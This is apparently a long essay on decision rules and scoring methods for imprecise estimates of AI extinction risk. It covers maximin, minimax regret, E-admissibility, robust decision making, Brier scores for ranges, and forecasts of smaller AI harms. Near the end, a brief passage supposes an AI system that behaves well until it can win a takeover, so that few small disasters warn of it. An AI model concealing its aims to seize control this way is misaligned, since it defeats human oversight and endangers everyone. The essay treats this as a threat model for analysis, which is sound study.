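Learning the risk is worth nothing to A when the action costs 1 or 100, because A would make the same choice whatever the answer. The information is worth most when the threshold is in the middle of the range. A speaker with an imprecise credence has no weights for the two ends, so they can't calculate a single value. But if the action costs 50, any weights would give a value between 0 and 22.5 units.

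Real research gives imperfect answers, but these can still be worth most of the 22.5 units that a perfect answer would be worth to A. A test of alignment that is right nine times out of ten would, as before, move A's estimate to either 86% or 14%. A would act only at 86%, gaining 36 units half the time, so the test is worth 18 units.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a more realistic version of this calculation. The decision-maker gives equal credence to seven possible initial risks from 1% to 99%, which average 50%, and testers examine the system while safety work lowers the risk. In eight scenarios with different rates of progress, testing raises the expected value of the outcome by 0.06% to 3.6%. In one scenario, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results allow an earlier launch. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lowers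 the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. The gains are small partly because the model assumes that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

Information has value only if it arrives in time and can change the estimate. The sceptics and concerned experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study expected the answers to even their best questions about the years to 2030 to change their estimates only a little. If they were right, someone with a wide range might value a clear answer highly but be unable to get one before the decision is due.

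### Whether governments should use the estimates at all

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers should not rely on these probabilities, however wide the range. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a theory, or by relying on personal judgement. For asteroids, astronomers can use the first two methods to estimate the risk from impacts larger than any they have seen, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one like it arrives. AI extinction has no close precedent and no such theory, so forecasters have only their judgement, and their judgements differ by orders of magnitude.

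They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't help much, because a record is a poor way to detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The first figure falls to roughly a hundred thousand if both answer the same questions, and to about a thousand if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. The exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but none of those questions would be much like human extinction. This is a serious problem for "5% to 95%", because the argument for cheap measures depends on the low end.

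Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that limits people's freedom must be able to justify this to them, especially if the burden falls much more heavily on some people than on others. Their example is restricting the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. People who stand to benefit from such models could reasonably ask why they should give them up because of a number that nobody can explain. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to private organisations using the same forecasts.

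They are particularly worried about multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. If billions of lives are at stake, a 1% risk seems to justify spending many times more on AI safety, or even stopping AI development. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, almost any probability seems to justify almost any cost. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. In the formula, c / (rL) approaches zero as L grows, so any range with a floor above zero would favour action in every case. Jones and Bostrom avoid the extreme version by counting only people alive today in their main calculations, though Jones's calculation still supports spending 15.8% of GDP.

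Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit many different estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if it is negligible. We can add such policies to the formula by letting b stand for an action's other benefits. The action is then worth its cost if

p > (c − b) / (rL)

Better computer security at AI companies, for example, would also protect them from ordinary thieves. If it costs 10 units and brings 12 units of other benefits, it is worth having whatever p(doom) is. If the other benefits are only 7 units, the threshold is a p(doom) of 3% when r is 0.1 and L is 1,000. Someone who trusts the range "5% to 95%" would still support the measure, but someone who accepts only policies whose other benefits cover their cost would not. In practice, these two people would disagree about cheap measures with thresholds between 0% and 5%.

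The essay's scepticism is harder to reconcile with its claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader pointed out in a comment below the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and a good policy should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. Others have replied that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one, so someone who avoids numbers is still judging how large the risk is.

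Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipate this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. A government that accepts this principle can reject a measure with a 3% threshold without believing the risk is below 3%. But companies that build dangerous technology also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and those people could ask for a justification too. The principle gives a much stronger reason to reject a ban on open models than to reject a requirement that companies report how they test their systems, because reporting restricts them very little.

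Another reader raised a problem with p itself. "Doing nothing" about an asteroid has a clear meaning, so we can compare the risk with and without an attempt to deflect it. The meaning is less clear for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers, who want products that do what they ask. The reader concluded that safety policies have no natural baseline and that probabilities are useless here. But probabilities can still help, since a policymaker can compare the risk on the present course with the risk if one more measure is added. To put "5% to 95%" into the formula, though, the policymaker has to know which safety efforts the speaker was already counting on. If the speaker chose 5% on the assumption that governments will adopt the measure, the risk without it is higher than 5%, and using 5% makes the measure look less valuable than it is.

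## How to choose when the range straddles the threshold

Someone who says "5% to 95%" cannot tell from the range alone whether to adopt the measure that costs 50 units and removes a tenth of the risk. If extinction is a loss of 1,000 units, the measure is worth its cost only when the risk is above 50%, the middle of the range. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have devised several rules for choosing in this position, which lead to different choices about this measure.

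If p is the probability of extinction without the measure, the expected outcome is −50 − 900p with it and −1,000p without it.

| Choice | Risk of 5% | Risk of 50% | Risk of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the measure | −95 | −500 | −905 |
| Do nothing | −50 | −500 | −950 |

At the low end, the measure costs 45 units more than it saves. At the high end, it saves 45 more than it costs.

An orthodox Bayesian averages the possible risks and acts on the result. An average of 50% gives a tie, but the average depends on how the person spreads their credence over the range. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the risk gave an average risk of 31%, which makes the measure 19 units worse than the alternative. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the chance of survival gave an average risk of 69%, which makes the measure 19 units better.

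Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is it always rational to satisfy Savage's axioms?*, argue that choosing a starting probability without any information is arbitrary, and that it can be more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise. This is a strong objection here, because an arbitrary choice between 31% and 69% would settle the decision. But a person who admits ignorance still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing is one of the options.

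### Judging each option by its worst case

Maximin expected utility is a rule for people who want a guarantee. They work out the worst expected utility each option could have across the range of probabilities, then choose the option whose worst is least bad. Both options are at their worst when the risk is 95%. The expected utility is then −905 with the measure and −950 with doing nothing, so they adopt the measure. The same rule let a person collect the $5 in Elga's pair of bets.

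In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if applying this rule to some set of probabilities. The most distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, is that if you like two bets equally, you should like a coin toss between them at least as much as either. With the urn of 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, a bet on blue could have any chance of winning from zero to two-thirds, and so could a bet on yellow. If you toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, your chance of winning is exactly one-third, whatever the proportion.

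The drawback is that the person chooses as if they were certain the risk was 95%. They would pay up to 95 units for the measure, although it saves only 50 if the risk is 50%, and only 5 if the risk is 5%. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, points out that maximin usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance. With a range of 0% to 100%, the person would pay up to 100 units. The main argument for a 95% ceiling was that higher estimates are hard to defend, which is a poor reason to act as if 95% were correct.

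### Ellsberg's urn

With Daniel Ellsberg's urn of red, blue and yellow marbles, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Maximin explains both preferences, because each favors the bet with the better worst case. Red has a one-third chance of winning, while blue might have none. "Blue or yellow" has a two-thirds chance, while "red or yellow" might have only one-third.

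Ellsberg tried such choices on leading economists and statisticians. Paul Samuelson's answers fitted the orthodox theory. Howard Raiffa's tended not to, and he felt guilty about it. Leonard Savage wrote the axioms that the common pattern violates, but he violated them too and stood by his choices on reflection. A minority consistently preferred the unknown odds, which Ellsberg thought just as reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites later experiments that suggest the common pattern is rarer than people usually assume.

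According to Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, many people in these situations don't expect the worst, but they act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. He proposed a rule that combines the best estimate with the worst case. Suppose a person's range is 5% to 95% and their best estimate is 20%. The measure loses by 30 units at 20%, but its worst case is 45 units better than the worst case of doing nothing. If the person's confidence in the best estimate is k, on a scale from 0 to 1, they adopt the measure when

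45 × (1 − k) > 30 × k

which means when k is below 60%. Unlike maximin, this rule gives some weight to what the person actually thinks likely. But it's hard to say what would make someone 60% confident in an estimate rather than 50%.

Raiffa argued that the common preferences are a mistake. Suppose a coin toss decides which bet you get. In the first offer, heads gives you the bet on red and tails gives you the bet on blue or yellow. In the second, heads gives you the bet on blue and tails gives you the bet on red or yellow. Someone with the common preferences prefers the first offer's bet whichever way the coin lands. But in each offer, every marble in the urn wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offers give a 50% chance of winning and neither is better. Ellsberg replied that combining the bets in this way may change the problem, and that people needn't find Raiffa's conclusion compelling.

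Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, object that anyone who accepts these preferences as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would consider absurd, such as refusing free information. In the urn example, suppose you hold the bet on "blue or yellow", which has a two-thirds chance of winning, and somebody offers to tell you whether the marble is yellow before you make a final choice between that bet and "red or yellow". If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the chance of red is at least one-third and the chance of blue might be zero, so under maximin you would switch to "red or yellow". You can foresee that listening would swap a known two-thirds chance of winning for one that might be only one-third, so you would rather not be told.

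Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such behaviour results from trade-offs that arise naturally when the odds are unknown. In this case, the information is harmless if you can commit in advance to keeping your bet. That makes the refusal easier to understand, though governments rarely bind themselves to plans made before the evidence came in.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the common pattern of choices comes from a suspicion that someone has rigged the urn. If so, the urn experiment gives little support for extra caution about extinction, since no opponent has set how hard AI is to align.

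### Regret and optimism

Maximin does not account for what a person wastes if the risk turns out to be small. Savage proposed a rule in 1951, minimax regret, that does. An option's regret at a given probability is how far it falls short of the best option at that probability, and the person chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The measure's largest regret is 45 units, at a risk of 5%. The largest regret from doing nothing is also 45 units, at a risk of 95%, so the two options tie under this rule.

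With two options like these, a person using minimax regret adopts the measure only if the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. Small changes to either end of the range can therefore change the choice. If the floor falls from 5% to 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate in 2022, the person does nothing. If the floor stays at 5% and the ceiling rises to Yampolskiy's 99.99%, they adopt the measure.

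The ranking of two options can also depend on a third that nobody would choose. Suppose someone proposes an emergency programme that costs 300 units and removes 40% of the risk. At a risk of 95% its expected outcome is −870, so the measure's regret there is 35 and the regret from doing nothing rises to 80. At 5% the programme has a regret of 280, so the rule ranks it last. But having it on the list breaks the tie in favour of the measure. Someone could therefore change a committee's decision by adding a proposal it was bound to reject.

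The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving some weight to the best case as well as the worst. If the weight on the worst case is w, the two options score

Adopt the measure: −905w − 95(1 − w)

Do nothing: −950w − 50(1 − w)

The measure scores higher only if w is more than 0.5. A weight of 1 gives maximin, and a weight of 0 assumes the best case. The rule makes a person's pessimism explicit, which is useful when two people agree about the evidence but disagree about what to do. But the evidence doesn't determine w. In this example, choosing w also has the same effect as choosing a single probability of 5% + (90% × w), so someone who thought the evidence was too thin to support a single probability has, in effect, still chosen one.

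### Rules that permit either choice

Levi and Walley accepted that a person may have no best option. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option if it is best for at least one probability in the set. Walley's rule, maximality, permits an option unless some other option is better for every probability in the set. Doing nothing is best below 50% and the measure is best above it, so both rules permit either option. Troffaes notes that the two rules always agree when there are two options.

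Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree about a third option. Suppose a half-measure costs 30 units and removes a twentieth of the risk. It beats the full measure if the risk is below 40%, and it beats doing nothing if the risk is above 60%. Maximality permits the half-measure because neither alternative beats it throughout the range, but E-admissibility rules it out because it is never the best of the three.

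Ruling out the half-measure makes sense because tossing a coin to choose between the full measure and doing nothing is 5 units better, whatever the risk is. The coin toss has an expected outcome of −25 − 950p, compared with −30 − 950p for the half-measure. Troffaes gives a similar example and counts ruling out such options as an advantage of E-admissibility. Minimax regret does worse here, because a person who followed it and couldn't toss the coin would choose the half-measure, whose largest regret is only 27.5.

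Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues explain in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another is better for every probability in the set. If the set contains only one probability, all three reduce to ordinary expected value. They differ in how they treat cases where no option is best for every probability in the set, which we can see by changing the price of the original measure.

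| Rule | Costs at which a person adopts the measure |
|---|---|
| Averaging, with a mean of 50% | Below 50 |
| Minimax regret | Below 50 |
| Hurwicz's rule, with three-quarters of the weight on the worst case | Below 72.5 |
| Maximin | Below 95 |
| E-admissibility and maximality | Must adopt below 5, may adopt from 5 to 95 |

If the price falls from 50 units to 49, a person who was indifferent should buy. E-admissibility and maximality still permit either choice until the price drops below 5. These rules don't go beyond the evidence, and they permit fewer options as the range narrows, but a government can defend nearly any decision with them. Some economists therefore use them only as a first step. They treat a choice as objectively rational if every probability in the set favours it, and settle the remaining cases by maximin. Bradley examined both rules with climate policy in mind and reached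 largely negative conclusions, finding that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

### When delay is costly too

These results assume that we know how large the loss from the measure would be. Suppose the measure is a delay in AI development, and the loss is the new medicine and other benefits that people go without. Nobody knows how large those benefits would be. Let the loss be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, so the midpoint is still 50, and let the delay remove a tenth of the risk as before.

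The worst expected outcome is now −100 − 855 = −955 with the delay and still −950 without it, so a person who follows maximin and supported the measure at a known cost of 50 should oppose the delay.

The recommendation from Hurwicz's rule also reverses. In the best case, where the delay does no harm and the risk is 5%, the expected outcome is −45 with the delay and −50 without it. The delay has the better best case and the worse worst case, so under this rule a person should choose it only if they are optimistic enough to give the worst case less than half the weight. Minimax regret still gives a tie, with a largest regret of 95 for either choice.

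The reversal depends on counting the full loss from delay even if extinction follows. Money spent on enforcing the delay should be counted this way, because it is gone whatever happens. But getting a cure ten years later is a loss only if people are still alive to use it. If the loss from delay is counted only when people survive, the worst expected outcome with the delay is about −870, and delay is again the maximin choice.

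Caution can also count against a measure that may backfire. Suppose the original measure still costs exactly 50 units, but might do anything from removing a quarter of the risk to increasing it by a twentieth. Its worst expected outcome is then about −1,048, so a person who follows maximin should reject it. People who want to pause AI development often appeal to caution, and so do people who fear that a pause would give the lead to someone more reckless. Either argument is incomplete unless it compares the worst case of pausing with the worst case of continuing.

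### Cluelessness

A rule that permits either choice is more troubling if it permits almost everything. The philosopher Hilary Greaves uses "complex cluelessness" for cases where an action's long-run effects matter a great deal, and people have reasons to expect both good and bad ones but can't tell how they balance. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) combines this idea with maximality. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which can save a child's life for roughly $5,000, with Make-A-Wish, which spends about $7,500 to grant an ill child's wish. Saving lives also affects future population size and much else. If even one reasonable set of probabilities makes the total effect worse than that of granting wishes, maximality permits giving to Make-A-Wish, even though saving lives looks like the obvious choice.

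The same reasoning could overturn the verdict on the measure that costs only 1 unit, which beats doing nothing by 4 to 94 units across the range. Suppose the measure also has unknown long-run side effects worth anywhere from −10 to +10 units, or up to a tenth of the loss from extinction. At a risk of 5%, it could then leave people 6 units worse off than doing nothing would, so maximality would no longer require it.

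DiGiovanni takes this to the extreme, arguing that impartial concern for everyone gives us no reason to prefer any action. He also uses maximality, which *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes as a natural way to extend expected value to sets of probabilities. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (June 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for essays and comments responding to him, and up to $50,000 more for an original solution or a decisive critique.

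One response is to estimate the long-run effects as well as possible and choose the option with the best expected value. Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" and allows that it may turn out to be correct, while Mogensen calls it naive. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, interprets cluelessness as having fragile credences, which new evidence could easily change, rather than imprecise ones. On that view, a person can be very unsure and still have a best option. But if we can only guess whether the long-run effects are good or bad, that option may rank best only because of the guess.

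Another reply compares the altruist to an amateur chess player, who has no idea which move a grandmaster would choose but can still have a good reason for a move, such as protecting the king. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because chess players know from millions of finished games that protecting the king tends to help, whereas nobody has yet observed the long-run effects of AI policy.

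A third reply limits the argument's scope. DiGiovanni himself says that it applies to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, and that people can still be guided by other values and moral norms. A government mainly concerned with people alive today can ignore most effects on distant centuries, and the remaining side effects of the cheap measure may well be too small to change the verdict.

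The philosopher Jon Williamson objects more broadly that imprecise beliefs lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that one purpose of these beliefs is to represent options a person can't rank, so it is unsurprising that they leave some options unranked. This defends imprecise credence as a description of what someone believes, but it doesn't help a person who has to vote on the measure.

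### Robust decision making

Planners in other fields have faced similar problems without agreeing on a rule for sets of probabilities. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts with planning for a single best-estimate future. Analysts start with a proposed plan and use computer models to see how it would do in many possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well across the whole range, even if another plan would do better in any particular future.

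Groves, Bloom and colleagues (2013), in *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans*, tried a simplified version with the El Dorado Irrigation District, a water agency in the foothills of California's Sierra Nevada. The agency has to make long-term plans without reliable probabilities for future water conditions or population changes. The method lets it ask which combinations of these would leave it short of water, and what it could do about them, before anyone agrees on how likely they are. Lempert (2016), in *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, quotes a planning director at a larger agency in southern California. When someone at a public meeting asked the director whether he trusted the climate models, he said that he didn't necessarily, but that he did trust the agency's contingency plans.

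For the measure that costs 50 units, a contingency plan might begin with a test. Suppose the test costs 5 units and correctly indicates whether the risk is above or below 50% nine times out of ten. Someone who adopts the measure only if the test indicates a risk above 50% will fall short of the best choice by at most 9.5 units, whatever the risk is. Someone who decides now could fall short by 45 units. Someone following maximin would still skip the test and adopt the measure at once, because at a risk of 95% the test is a waste of money.

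The plan with the test is robust in the sense that it never does much worse than the alternatives. But at a risk of 95%, even the best choice leaves an expected loss of 905 units, which few people would call acceptable. An analyst would therefore look for measures that remove much more than a tenth of the risk, instead of arguing further about which rule to apply to this measure.

The approach is harder to use for AI than for water. Hydrologists can check their models against measured rainfall and river flows, and an agency that underestimates a drought can usually buy water or ration it while it builds something better. Nobody has a comparable model of how people might lose control of AI. Contingency plans also need warning signs that appear early enough for people to respond, and they can't depend on learning from a failure that causes extinction.

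## Whether a stated range can be shown right or wrong

People usually judge forecasters by what happens. That doesn't work for extinction, which can happen only once and would leave nobody to grade the forecast. If people are still alive in 2100, a speaker who said "5% to 95%" can say the range allowed for survival. Survival would count against the high end, since it is nineteen times as probable at a risk of 5% as at 95%, but the speaker never claimed that the high end was correct.

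### Grading a single probability

A single probability for an observable event is easy to grade with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

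A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so no single outcome can make it look very good or very bad.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting the credence they actually hold. Someone whose credence is q and who reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

One scoring rule penalizes a forecast by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person who believes the probability is q but reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The report affects only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. Someone with a credence of 20% therefore expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.25 for saying 50%. Other rules that look reasonable reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the gap itself, the same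 person would expect 0.32 for saying 20% and only 0.20 for saying 0%.

Even the Brier score fails to reward honesty about extinction, because the grader can collect the penalty only if people survive. A forecaster who states a probability p but believes q expects to pay (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = 0, however worried the forecaster is. As with the bet on extinction, the solution is to pay up front. The forecaster pays (1 − p)² now, and if people survive to an agreed date, the two sides adjust the total to p². Someone who says 5% pays 0.9025 now and gets 0.90 back on survival, while someone who says 95% pays 0.0025 now and owes another 0.90 later. Forecasters then expect to pay least by stating the probability they believe, if money keeps its value and both sides trust each other to settle decades later.

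### Why ranges have no equivalent score

One could try to apply the Brier score to a range in several ways. Because "5% to 95%" is centred on 50%, each method below gives it the same penalty whether or not the event happens.

| Method | "5% to 95%" | "0% to 100%" | "50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the probability in the range closest to the outcome | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Score the midpoint | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
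| Average the penalty over the range | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Score the probability furthest from the outcome | 0.9025 | 1 | 0.25 |

Under the most lenient method, everybody should say "0% to 100%". If the grader averages the penalties across the range or uses the furthest probability, people who hold the wide range should say "50%" instead. If the grader uses the midpoint, "5% to 95%" and "50%" get the same score, so they have no reason to prefer either answer.

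A different scoring formula would not solve the problem. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, adapted the Brier score to forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. In the 2012 journal version, they proved that if the penalty is a single real number that changes smoothly with the forecast, no such score can be strictly proper, which would require the honest report to be the only best one.

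Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, gives a short argument that shows why. Suppose a rule charges someone who says "5% to 50%" a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens. Under the Brier score, a forecast of exactly 40% also costs 0.36 if the event happens, and 0.16 if it doesn't. There are then three possibilities for what the range costs if the event doesn't happen:

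- If it costs more than 0.16, saying "40%" is never worse and sometimes better, so nobody should report the range.
- If it costs less than 0.16, people who really believe 40% should report the range.
- If it costs exactly 0.16, the rule treats the two reports as the same.

Some single forecast will always match the range, whether or not the number is 0.36, because the penalty for a single forecast passes through every value from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%.

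Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, restate the result as six assumptions that can't all be true: (1) beliefs can be sets of probabilities; (2) inaccuracy is a number; (3) it depends only on the belief and the truth; (4) it is similar for similar beliefs; (5) if a belief is rational, so is any other that is at least as accurate whatever the truth; and (6) rational people regard their own belief as the only rational one. Dropping the fourth doesn't help much, because the inaccuracy score would then have to jump almost everywhere.

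Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, would give up the assumption that the inaccuracy of a range is a single number. Schoenfield argues that this doesn't help with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. A range centred on 50% must get the same grade for accuracy whether the coin lands heads or tails, and so must a credence of exactly 50%. If the range got the better grade, it would do so however the coin landed, so nobody should have a credence of 50%, even for a fair coin. The range therefore can't be more accurate than the 50% credence, whether the grade is a number, a set of numbers or something else. She concludes that if such evidence requires a range, the reason can't be accuracy.

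Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree but still see a place for ranges. They drop the assumption that people must regard their own belief as the only rational one, and prove that any scoring method meeting a few other reasonable conditions gives each range the same score as a single number inside it, such as the midpoint. In their view, a range reflects the quality of someone's evidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. They imagine a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, and someone else who believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but only the historian has good evidence. Similarly, a perfect score on an extinction forecast wouldn't show that the forecaster had good reasons for it.

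Even if 50% and "5% to 95%" are equally accurate, a speaker may not be free to switch between them at will. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield develop an account on which, without new evidence, switching from a single number to a range is always irrational, though the reverse can be rational.

### Scores that depend on how people use a range

Recent proposals avoid the impossibility result by bringing in the person who will act on the forecast. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes a scheme in which the forecaster reports a range, the decision-maker then draws a weight at random, and the forecaster receives a share of the results. If the weight on the high end is a quarter, the decision-maker converts "5% to 95%" to 27.5% and acts on that figure. If the forecaster had narrowed the range to "20% to 80%",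 the decision-maker would have acted on 35% instead. Since the forecaster doesn't know the weight in advance, only an honest range gives the right figure for every possible draw.

The forecaster must also use the same random weights to judge their expected pay. Levi's speaker, who thinks any exact number would be arbitrary, might refuse.

*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, examines which single forecasts a person would be willing to submit for an ordinary score, rather than scoring the range itself. If the person follows Levi's rule, these are exactly the probabilities in their set. But someone with a range of 5% to 95% who follows maximin will submit only 50%, because it guarantees a Brier penalty of 0.25 and every other forecast risks a larger one. Under another proper score, the forecast that guarantees a fixed penalty is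 about 58%, so this person would submit that instead. A published 50% may therefore come from a cautious person with a very wide range, and it may reflect the scoring rule more than the risk from AI.

In *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue that a range can be evaluated only relative to a decision and a model of how the data arise, such as repeated tosses of a coin whose bias keeps changing. They compare a calibrated forecaster to an insurer who sets prices from the forecasts and neither makes nor loses money in the long run. With single probabilities, the best-scoring forecast is also calibrated, but with ranges it may not be. So even a range for the chance of rain can do well on scoring and badly on calibration. Neither can be checked for a range on extinction, because there is no long run of outcomes to compare it with.

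### What precision is worth

Lewis cites *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), in which Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts about world politics and found that rounding made them less accurate. The loss of accuracy did not depend on short time horizons, extreme probabilities or the choice of scoring rule.

A study that large can detect very small effects. If events of some kind happen 12% of the time, rounding the forecast to 10% adds only 0.0004 to the average Brier penalty, and a grader would need about 4,200 independent questions to distinguish that difference reliably from luck. If the events happen 5% of the time, about four questions are enough to tell a forecaster who says 5% from one who says 50%. Extinction provides at most one question, which is too few even to tell those two forecasters apart.

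The tournament's questions were about elections, conflicts and treaties, and forecasters could look up similar cases, so its results provide little evidence about p(doom). But they are evidence against habitually answering "5% to 95%". If a grader scores the range at its midpoint, a person who gives it for events that happen 10% of the time will have an average Brier score of 0.25, while someone who says 10% will average 0.09 (lower is better).

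### Testing the views behind each end

People can test the views behind the two ends of the range, although nobody can score the range itself. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk. The interviews produced 75 questions, arranged in trees that show how the answer to one would affect the probability of another.

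Suppose person A is torn between a 5% risk of extinction if alignment is easy and a 95% risk if it is hard. A names three experiments that researchers will finish by 2030. Each has a 10% chance of an alarming result if alignment is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard, independently of the others. If all three results are alarming, the "easy" view has a total Brier penalty of 2.43 and the "hard" view has 0.03. The combined likelihood ratio is 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 in favor of the "hard" view, so A should now put the risk of extinction at nearly 95%. If A still says "5% to 95%", A has to explain why the experiments didn't count.

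Real indicators are much weaker, as participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study expected. The institute also plans to use the questions from its 2022 tournament that resolve by 2030, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. One question is how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will have been declared, and both superforecasters and experts expected about two. The answers will help show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ from others in their views about long-term risk, which would be evidence about whom to trust but only indirect evidence about extinction.

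We can check today whether a range is consistent with the speaker's other beliefs. A speaker who gives "5% to 95%" for extinction by 2100 can't put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least half of humanity by then below 5%, or be certain that nobody will build AI capable of killing everyone. We can also ask for separate ranges for 2030, 2050 and 2100. If the answer is "5% to 95%" each time, the speaker is claiming at least a 5% risk within a few years, and may not have thought about the date. Someone who gives the range for each of 21 mutually exclusive outcomes has contradicted themselves, because the probabilities would add up to at least 105%. These tests can show that a speaker is inconsistent, but not that the range is correct.

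### Forecasts of smaller harms

Forecasts of smaller AI-caused disasters could be checked afterwards, because people would survive to count the losses. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a 2026 project whose members include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, has AI systems estimate the chances of AI-caused disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), these systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

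Extinction would count as a disaster of this size, so anyone who accepts these figures must put the risk of extinction from AI by 2050 below 5%, outside the range "5% to 95%". The figures don't rule out a higher risk by 2100. The AI systems probably learned from the same public arguments as human forecasters. If so, their agreement with human sceptics is not independent evidence.

Harford thinks we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, but how much depends on how the two are related. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths. If each tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, the chance of at least 800 million deaths is about 1%. If each tenfold increase cuts it to a third, the chance is about 0.09%. Accurate forecasts of small disasters can't show which pattern holds for very large ones.

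A deliberate takeover may not follow such a pattern. An AI system that behaved well until it could win would cause few small disasters first, so a decade without them would be only weak evidence of safety. A decade with many small disasters could even reduce the risk of extinction if it led governments to impose stricter controls.

Forecasts of smaller harms also need clear wording. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel about financial losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, and the answers are fairly easy to check. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the late-2025 study of 272 AI experts estimated a one-in-five chance that within five years AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. After five years, people could agree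 that nobody had died but disagree about whether the forecast had come true, because AI could have gained a dangerous capability without harming anyone.

### What forecasters gain from ranges and numbers

Forecasters who don't expect to be graded may still state a wide range to avoid criticism. Schervish and colleagues describe a bookmaker who has to quote prices to a gambler who already knows the result. If the bookmaker can set separate prices for buying and selling a $1 ticket, he can avoid any loss by offering to buy at nothing and sell at $1, but nobody can then infer his beliefs from his prices. Public forecasters are in a similar position, because critics will judge them after the result is known. A wider range gives those critics less to criticise, whether or not the forecaster's evidence is weak.

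A striking number can attract attention instead. Hubinger's "over 10%" was part of a wave of warnings from Anthropic researchers that, in Scribner's words, "shook the world". His estimate also carries little risk of embarrassment. At 11%, humanity would still have an 89% chance of surviving the decade, so survival would hardly count against him. This doesn't show that Hubinger is insincere or mistaken, since someone who believes the risk is high also has a good reason to want attention.

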